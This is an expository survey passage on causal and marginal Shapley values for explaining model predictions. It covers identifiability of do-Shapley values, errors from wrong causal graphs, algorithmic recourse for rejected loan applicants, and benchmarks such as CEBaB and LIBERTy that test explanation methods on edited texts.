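Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, consider cases where there is no program to run. For example, a video streaming company might want to know how much discounts, sales calls and software bugs each contribute to keeping customers. The value function is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the real outcome, so the company must also infer the effects on Y from its records.

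Jung and colleagues prove that these do-Shapley values are identifiable if no feature shares a hidden cause with anything it directly affects, even through a chain of hidden causes. A computer can check this condition quickly, whereas checking every subset of n features would take up to 2ⁿ tests. The example of the applicant with well-off relatives fails this condition because the relatives affect both income and savings.

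In two common cases, the formula becomes simple. If there are no hidden common causes at all, then

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_R] × Π P(xⱼ | features before j)

where the sum runs over all values of the dropped features and the product over the dropped features themselves. If no feature affects another, and no hidden cause links a feature to the outcome, then

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_R] × P(x_R)

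The second formula is marginal removal, with the average real outcome in place of the program's output.

A researcher can estimate these quantities by reweighting the recorded cases to resemble the result of an intervention, or by modeling the outcome. Jung and colleagues also combine the two approaches in an estimator whose error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the outcome model. It therefore converges on the right answer if either part is correct, a property called double robustness. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 cases, it still converged when they deliberately misspecified one part.

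They also compared how well two methods ranked the features, using the true do-Shapley values as the target. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking and −1 the opposite:

| Simulated graph | Combined estimator | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Some hidden common causes | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| Features do not affect one another | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The choice of target favours the combined estimator, but the negative correlations show that conditional scores can badly mislead someone who reads them as effects.

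Double robustness does not protect against a wrong graph. Jung and colleagues use the graph to derive both the weights and the outcome model, so an error in the graph can make both parts estimate the wrong quantity.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) instead trains a whole SCM and simulates the interventions in it. This works with complex graphs without a new formula for each one. But it has no doubly robust guarantee, and errors in the learned model can carry over into the scores. The method also assumes the graph is known, and the paper lists sensitivity to a wrong graph as a limitation.

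### Exact scores for a learned model

Once an SCM is available, the remaining difficulty is the number of subsets to evaluate. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* reduces this number by finding subsets that must have the same value. Suppose that age affects income, income affects savings, and the output depends only on savings. The algorithm starts with all three features set. Since setting savings blocks the influence of the other two, every set that contains savings has the same value, and the algorithm evaluates only one of them. It then removes savings, which leaves {age, income}. Setting income blocks the influence of age, so this set has the same value as {income}, and one evaluation covers both. After removing income, the algorithm evaluates {age} and then the empty set, for a total of four evaluations instead of eight.

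In general, the algorithm takes the largest set in each class of equivalent sets and removes, one at a time, each feature that can still reach the output without passing through another member. The paper proves that this procedure finds every class. The computing time is proportional to

r × (d + e + T)

where r is the number of classes, d the number of features, e the number of arrows, and T the time needed to evaluate v once. If r is too large, a variant of the method explores as many new classes as a fixed budget allows and estimates the rest.

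Across 156 real datasets, r was often far below 2^d. Once the budget reached r, the error fell to machine precision, while standard estimators still made errors with twice that budget.

The paper also shortens the check for identifiability. All the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so d checks are enough, one for each feature. A single failed check therefore affects the scores of every feature. In the lending example, the unknown effect a of income on savings also appears in the score of savings.

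The scores are exact only for the causal model that the researchers supplied. The datasets came without causal graphs, so the researchers ran a search algorithm to find them. It left the direction of some arrows undecided, and the researchers chose those directions with a simple greedy procedure. They then fitted equations to the resulting graph and assumed this SCM was correct. If an arrow pointed the wrong way, the method would still compute scores to machine precision, but the scores would be wrong. The researchers left sensitivity to a wrong graph for future work.

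### What a wrong arrow costs

Suppose there are no hidden causes and income affects savings, so that the refused applicant's scores are −14 for income and −6 for savings. An analyst instead assumes that savings affect income, perhaps because savings can pay for training that leads to a better job. In the data, each extra thousand of savings goes with an extra thousand of income. The scores become −7.5 for income and −12.5 for savings, so the main reason for the refusal changes from income to savings, even though the program, the applicant and the data are the same.

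The analyst left out an indirect effect of 4 points and wrongly included one of 2.5 points, which together make up the error of 6.5 points. Both effects would be small if income and savings were weakly related. A wrong arrow therefore causes the largest errors when it connects strongly related features, for which the choice of method also matters most.

A missing arrow can remove a feature from the explanation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) multiplies each feature's contributions by a weight, its share of the total causal effects in a graph learned from data. A feature with no path to the target gets a weight of zero, so if the learned graph lacks the only arrow leading from a feature towards the target, that feature scores zero even if the predictive model relies on it. Since the method rescales the scores to add up to the prediction, other features receive the lost credit.

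### An arrow of zero strength

The example in which an arrow with no effect changed the asymmetric Shapley values used XOR, the function that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is 1. To see what happens as the link gains strength, let the features agree with probability ½(1 + ε), where ε is the strength of the link between them. For the input (0, 1), the output is 1. The scores of the first and second features are then:

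| Assumed graph | Asymmetric scores | Symmetric causal scores |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow, ε = 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| First affects second, ε = 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| First affects second, ε = 0.1 | 0, 0.55 | 1/4, 0.30 |

The asymmetric scores jump as soon as the analyst adds the arrow, while the symmetric causal scores change only as the link becomes stronger. The same jump appeared when Heskes and colleagues trained neural networks on XOR data, with 100 networks for each link strength they tested.

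No finite dataset can distinguish a link of zero strength from an extremely weak one, so the asymmetric scores in this example depend on what the analyst believes about whether the link exists. Someone who orders the features by time may accept this dependence, because one event precedes another however weakly they are connected. It is harder to accept when the order comes from a search algorithm that might add or drop a weak link from one sample to the next.

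Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. They give each feature a weight that moves it earlier or later within the orders that the graph permits. A user can vary one weight to see whether that feature's score depends heavily on its position. An extreme weight can act like an extra arrow, but no weight can remove or reverse an existing one, so the check cannot reveal an arrow that points the wrong way. They also report that replacing the assumed graph with another changes the scores.

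### Tests with damaged graphs

Few researchers have measured how much accuracy a method loses when its graph is wrong. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did so in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, for a method designed for thousands of features, such as the activity of genes in a cell. Ordinary integrated gradients moves every feature in a straight line from a reference value to its actual value and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. The causal version also follows the arrows of a graph, so a regulator gene that affects a target gene gets credit for the part of the target's change that it explains. A second model, trained on the data, estimates the strength of each arrow.

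Michiels and colleagues removed, added or reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows. Missing and reversed arrows made the attributions worse, but the method tolerated extra ones, probably because the second model can give an unnecessary arrow a strength near zero but cannot restore a missing arrow or turn a reversed one around. The method might not tolerate an extra arrow between two features that share a hidden cause, because the second model would fit the strong association between them as if it were an effect.

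An imperfect graph can still be useful. For real cells stimulated with interferon-β, a signalling protein, only an approximate graph was available, but the causal method ranked the regulators behind the cells' response higher than ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did. Neither of those methods uses a graph. Genetics is a favourable case because biologists often know which gene regulates which. A bank has less evidence about whether income affects savings or the reverse.

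### Whether removal avoids the problem

Defenders of marginal removal can reply that auditing the program doesn't require knowing the causal model. Critics answer that using the scores to describe real changes in people's circumstances also assumes a causal graph, one in which no feature affects another. Jung and colleagues note that marginal scores match do-Shapley values under that assumption but not in general.

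Leaving out the arrows can still be safer than guessing them. The marginal scores of −10 and −10 are wrong by 4 points if income affects savings, and by 2.5 if savings affect income. Drawing an arrow gives no error if its direction is right, but an error of 6.5 points if it is reversed. If these are the only two possibilities, drawing the arrow gives a smaller average error when the analyst is more than 50% sure of its direction. If we average squared errors instead, to give large errors more weight, the analyst should be at least 69% sure before drawing the arrow from income to savings. If a hidden cause explains the whole association, the marginal scores are exactly right and either arrow makes them worse.

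Another option is to report a range. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim do this for counterfactual Shapley values, which take into account what happened in the particular case and often cannot be determined exactly from the available data. They tested classifiers on images of digits in which colour was correlated with the digit, except that every zero was white. Changing the hue setting has no effect on a white digit, and for images of zeros the range for hue's score always included 0. Shapley values based on do() average over all images, so they gave hue a nonzero score for the ordinary classifier even on images of zeros.

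For the refused applicant, suppose the analyst is confident that income affects savings and that the relatives affect both in the same direction, but does not know how much of the association is due to each. The effect a then lies between 0 and 0.4, so income scores between −14 and −10 and savings between −10 and −6. Income therefore counts at least as much as savings. If the analyst also considers it possible that savings affect income, income's score could be as small in size as −7.5 and savings' as large as −12.5, so savings could count more than income.

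## Which scores predict the effects of real changes

Even if the bank settles how much of the link between income and savings is causal, the refused applicant may still ask whether a rise in their income would raise the program's output by the amount that income's score suggests. To find out, someone has to make the change, or simulate it, and compare the result with the score. Deletion tests don't do this, because their results depend on another removal rule. Few researchers have made the comparison, and several of their tests were certain to favour one kind of score.

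### Loan entries set to the average

Chen and colleagues used records from LendingClub, a site where people lent money to one another. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, from features such as age, the amount requested and the number of open bank accounts. This model is linear in the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, changed as many as ten of them to their mean values, one after another, and recorded how far the log odds fell. The log odds fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

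In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. Working down the marginal ranking from the highest score therefore produces the largest possible fall at every step. The result agrees with the view that removal is an experiment on the program, but the marginal ranking would have done best in this test on any data.

Chen and colleagues present the scores as a way to help applicants learn what they would have to change to get a loan. Their test overwrites the program's inputs, so it cannot show what an applicant's actions would do. Applicants cannot change their age to the average, and one who takes a second job may also end up with more savings and smaller debts, which would change the prediction further.

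### Forty genes among a thousand

Chen and colleagues also argue for conditional removal in the same paper. In the health survey example, conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, and reduced the credit given to the other features. They suggest that an auditor could use this behaviour to detect a model that relies on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates, although they add that a correlation analysis could do the same. They did not compare either kind of score with the effect of losing weight. Marginal scores would have been a poor guide to health too, because higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered this model's predicted risk of death.

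In their last experiment, they simulated the outcome, so they knew which genes affected it. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity of those 40 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with conditional values and once with marginal ones. However many top-ranked genes they counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

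For example, suppose two genes almost always rise and fall together, but only the first affects the response. A Lasso tends to keep one of them, and with noisy data it may keep the second. If it does, marginal removal gives the first gene a score of zero. Conditional removal divides the credit about evenly between the two, so both become candidates for laboratory testing.

This supports the view that removal measures information, but the advantage came partly from the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal scores also found more of the 40 genes. The two solutions worked about equally well, but fitting the Elastic Net took seconds and preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

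Conditional scores can therefore help identify candidates without predicting what any candidate does. In the example with two genes, each gets half the credit, although changing the first would have the full effect and changing the second would have none. The test also counts only the genes in the formula as correct. In a living cell, a gene that regulates one of the 40 would also affect the response, but the test would penalize a causal Shapley value for crediting it.

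### Advice to rejected applicants

Research on algorithmic recourse asks what people can do to reverse a program's decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise advice that comes straight from counterfactual explanations, which name the smallest change in the entries that would flip the decision. They imagine a bank that lends if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

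An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is below the required $225,000. A counterfactual explanation would give a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 as sufficient. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of 13% is enough, rather than the 33% in the explanation.

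Advice can also fail altogether if it doesn't account for how changing one feature affects others. In another of their examples, a model is used to advise rice farmers to move to higher ground to increase their yield. Temperature falls by about 1 °C per 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve after the move. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features listed for change in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, produce the values given in the explanation if and only if those features have no effects on others.

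Karimi and colleagues then tried both kinds of advice on German credit data with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The standard advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. The researchers measured effort by dividing each change by the feature's range and adding up the results. Across 50 rejected people, the standard advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the bank used a logistic regression and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

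These percentages support the view that an explanation needs a causal model of the features, but the design of the comparison favours that view. Karimi and colleagues used the same causal model to choose the advice and to evaluate it, and they prove that their method can never do worse under those conditions. They obtained the model's equations by linear regression, and nobody reapplied for a loan. Their measure of effort is also debatable. In the salary example, a $10,000 raise counts as about half as hard as saving an extra $5,000, and many applicants would disagree.

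### Why a Shapley value is not the effect of an action

Karimi and colleagues compared two kinds of advice, not two kinds of Shapley value. We can make the second comparison with the applicant who earns 30 thousand and has savings of 10 thousand, assuming that income affects savings and that there are no hidden causes:

| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | −10 | −10 |
| Conditional score | −11.5 | −8.5 |
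| Causal score | −14 | −6 |
| Rise in the program's output if the applicant brings this feature alone up to the average | 18 | 10 |

No row of scores matches the last row. Marginal removal gives the right score for savings, which affect nothing else, but the wrong score for income. The causal scores correctly give more weight to income, but they understate both effects, even though they come from the correct causal model.

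The Shapley formula causes the mismatch. The causal value function gives the correct effect of income, v(income) − v(nothing) = 52 − 70 = −18, but the formula averages this with −10, which is what income adds once someone has fixed the savings. Averaging makes the scores add up to the applicant's total shortfall of 20 points, whereas the effects of separate actions add up to 28. An applicant who wants to know the effect of one action therefore needs the difference in v, not the Shapley value.

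Real actions may not fit do() either. Setting savings to a fixed value cuts the link between savings and income, as if the applicant stopped saving. Karimi and colleagues point out that someone who borrows money from family would normally keep saving, so they model the borrowed money as an amount added to savings and leave the savings equation in place. If the applicant's income rises to 50 and they also receive a gift of 10 thousand, their savings become 10 + 8 + 10 = 28 and their score 78. With do(income = 50, savings = 20), the score would be 70.

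### Advice based on the wrong equations

A bank that gives causal advice has to estimate how its applicants' circumstances affect one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) tested what happens when those estimates are wrong. It simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings, so that the true equations were known. Several methods then learned the equations from data and recommended the cheapest action that should reverse a rejection. The table gives the share of people for whom the action worked under the true equations:

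| How the method obtained the equations | Bank uses logistic regression | Bank uses neural network | Bank uses random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the true ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Fitted flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Averaged over many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failures in the first column were probably near misses. The smallest change that succeeds takes the applicant just over the threshold, so a small error in the equations leaves them just below it. The advice from straight-line equations required changes averaging 15.4% of a feature's range, compared with 15.8% for advice from the true equations. The method with a safety margin was more reliable but required more effort from applicants, with changes averaging 18.0%.

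All the methods received the correct causal graph, and the simulation had no hidden common causes. A bank that had to guess the direction of an arrow in the graph could do worse. The paper also left out advice that ignores causal relations, because it was unclear whether such advice allows the other features to change. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a poor causal model is better than none.

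Most work on recourse assumes that nothing about a person changes except their action and its consequences, but by the time someone reapplies they may have fallen ill or moved to a city with higher rents. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) allows some of these hidden circumstances to change between the two decisions, and develops methods that use records of the same person before and after acting. With such records, a researcher can test the assumed relation between the two occasions and, if it doesn't fit the data, learn the effects of recourse directly from the pairs, which comes much closer to answering the applicant's question than overwriting entries on old forms.

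Even advice that reliably changes the decision may not change the outcome. An applicant could borrow from a friend for a month to raise their bank balance, which would improve their score without making them more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls this gaming and proposes designing the model and the advice together, so that the recommended actions improve people's true qualifications. It reports that causal recourse substantially reduces the incentive to game the model and makes the model's predictions more accurate.

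### Edited restaurant reviews

Changing a text is much easier than changing someone's income. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambience and noise, and each could be positive, negative or absent. For example, a review that praised the lobster might be rewritten to complain about it, or to not mention the food. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, each rated from one to five stars by five people.

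The collection measures two effects of each edit, one on human readers and one on a model that predicts the rating. The model here is BERT, a language model from 2018:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in readers' rating (stars) | Change in the model's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

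Service affects the model almost 50% more strongly than it affects readers. A score that correctly describes the model would therefore mislead a restaurant owner who wanted to know how much improving the service would please customers.

Abraham and colleagues asked how well existing explanation methods predict the change in the model's output for each edit. One measure of error considers only the direction of the predicted change across the five star ratings, and another also considers its size. Lower is better for both:

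| Method | Error in direction | Error in direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Finds another review with the desired aspects and uses its output | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Fits a linear model of the output to all four aspects | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Compares average outputs for reviews that differ in the aspect | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| INLP: erases the aspect from the model's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM: retrains the model to ignore the aspect | 0.78 | 0.86 |
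| ConceptSHAP: Shapley values for the aspects | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Guesses at random | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The second and third rows show how confusing observation with intervention increases error. Reviews that praise the service also tend to praise the food, so a comparison of averages mixes the effects of the two. The linear model adjusts for the other aspects and has smaller errors.

ConceptSHAP did worse than guessing on both measures, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The methods in the first three rows take the aspect's new value as an input, and ConceptSHAP does not. It gives service the same score whether the edit makes good service bad or deletes it from the review, and no single score can predict both results. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt the method, which originally scored each concept's contribution to a model's accuracy.

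ConceptSHAP trains an extra network to make the best possible prediction from each set of concepts, so its scores roughly fit the view that removal measures information. Its poor result is a reason not to use such scores to predict the effect of an edit. The benchmark gives no basis for choosing between marginal and causal Shapley values, because it tested neither, and because its editors held the other aspects constant, which left no indirect effects to measure.

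### Texts generated from a causal model

A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), includes indirect effects. The researchers wrote structural causal models for three tasks: predicting violence against nurses, detecting a disease from a patient's post, and judging job applications. For each example, the causal model generates values for at least eight concepts, such as gender, education and seniority, and GPT-4o turns them into a text of about 300 words. To change a concept, the researchers set its value, update the concepts it affects, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same narrative template and background details. In one case, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care.

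The correct answer for each change is the difference in the explained model's output between the two texts. This is a total effect, the quantity that Heskes and colleagues think an explanation should capture. The second column below gives the error, and the third the share of comparisons in which a method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect on a given output:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct comparisons |
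|---|---|---|
| Matches texts using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matches texts on their other concepts, using predicted probabilities | 0.44 | 69% |
| Asks a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erases the concept from the internal representation (disease task only) | 0.65 | 46% |

The last two methods did about as well as chance at choosing the larger effect. Rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well there because people had written the correct answers by editing texts, and language models edit in much the same way. If so, a method's score on the older benchmark partly reflected how well it imitated human editors.

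The new benchmark also has biases. The winning method matches texts using a fine-tuned DeBERTa network, and one of the five models it was tested on was also a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.52 for the runner-up on GPT-4o. The runner-up selects texts in which the other concepts stay the same, which is better suited to estimating a direct effect than the total effect the benchmark measures. Some of its error may therefore come from estimating a different effect.

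The results also give little support to the idea that a method needs the causal graph. The best-performing method doesn't use one. Toker and colleagues also tried four instructions for the language model that rewrote the texts. The instruction to hold every other concept fixed had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and more correct comparisons (58% against 54%) than the one that distinguished confounders from mediators, although they describe the latter as the best. They tested the instructions only on job applications and three of the five models.

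Shapley values again did poorly. Toker and colleagues used ConceptSHAP to rank concepts for a whole dataset. They listed its top three concepts in two cases, and each list included only one of the three concepts with the largest effects. All the explained models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### A robot arm

A robot arm should be an ideal subject for causal Shapley values, because engineers know how its parts affect one another. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, trained a neural network to move a lever to a target angle. The network has eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its outputs control how each joint moves and whether the gripper opens or closes.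 They used the network to control a real arm for 15 trials and explained its outputs at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

Marginal removal generally gave more credit to the distances, and the causal rule gave more to the joint angles, which come earlier in the causal order. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances received over half of the marginal credit for three of the four outputs. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they agree better with the human intuition that a network controlling the joints needs their positions.

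Intuition is weak evidence here, and the causal scores do not always match it. When the arm grasped the lever, the causal rule gave the lever's angle the lowest score overall, which Remman and colleagues call "curious" because the position of the lever should matter for grasping it. They suspect that features earlier in the order received some of its credit.

The causal order was also partly wrong. The target angle has no causal link to the other inputs, but the software required a place for it, so Remman and colleagues put it first and relied on the method to find that it had no indirect effect. The order also implied that the joints affect the gripper's opening, which the researchers say is not necessarily true.

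They did not check either set of scores against an intervention, although two kinds would be possible with the arm. To measure the effect of a real movement, a researcher could move one joint, let the distances to the lever change with it, and record the network's new output. To measure the effect of an overwritten input, the researcher could then return the joint to its old position and change only the joint reading that the network receives.
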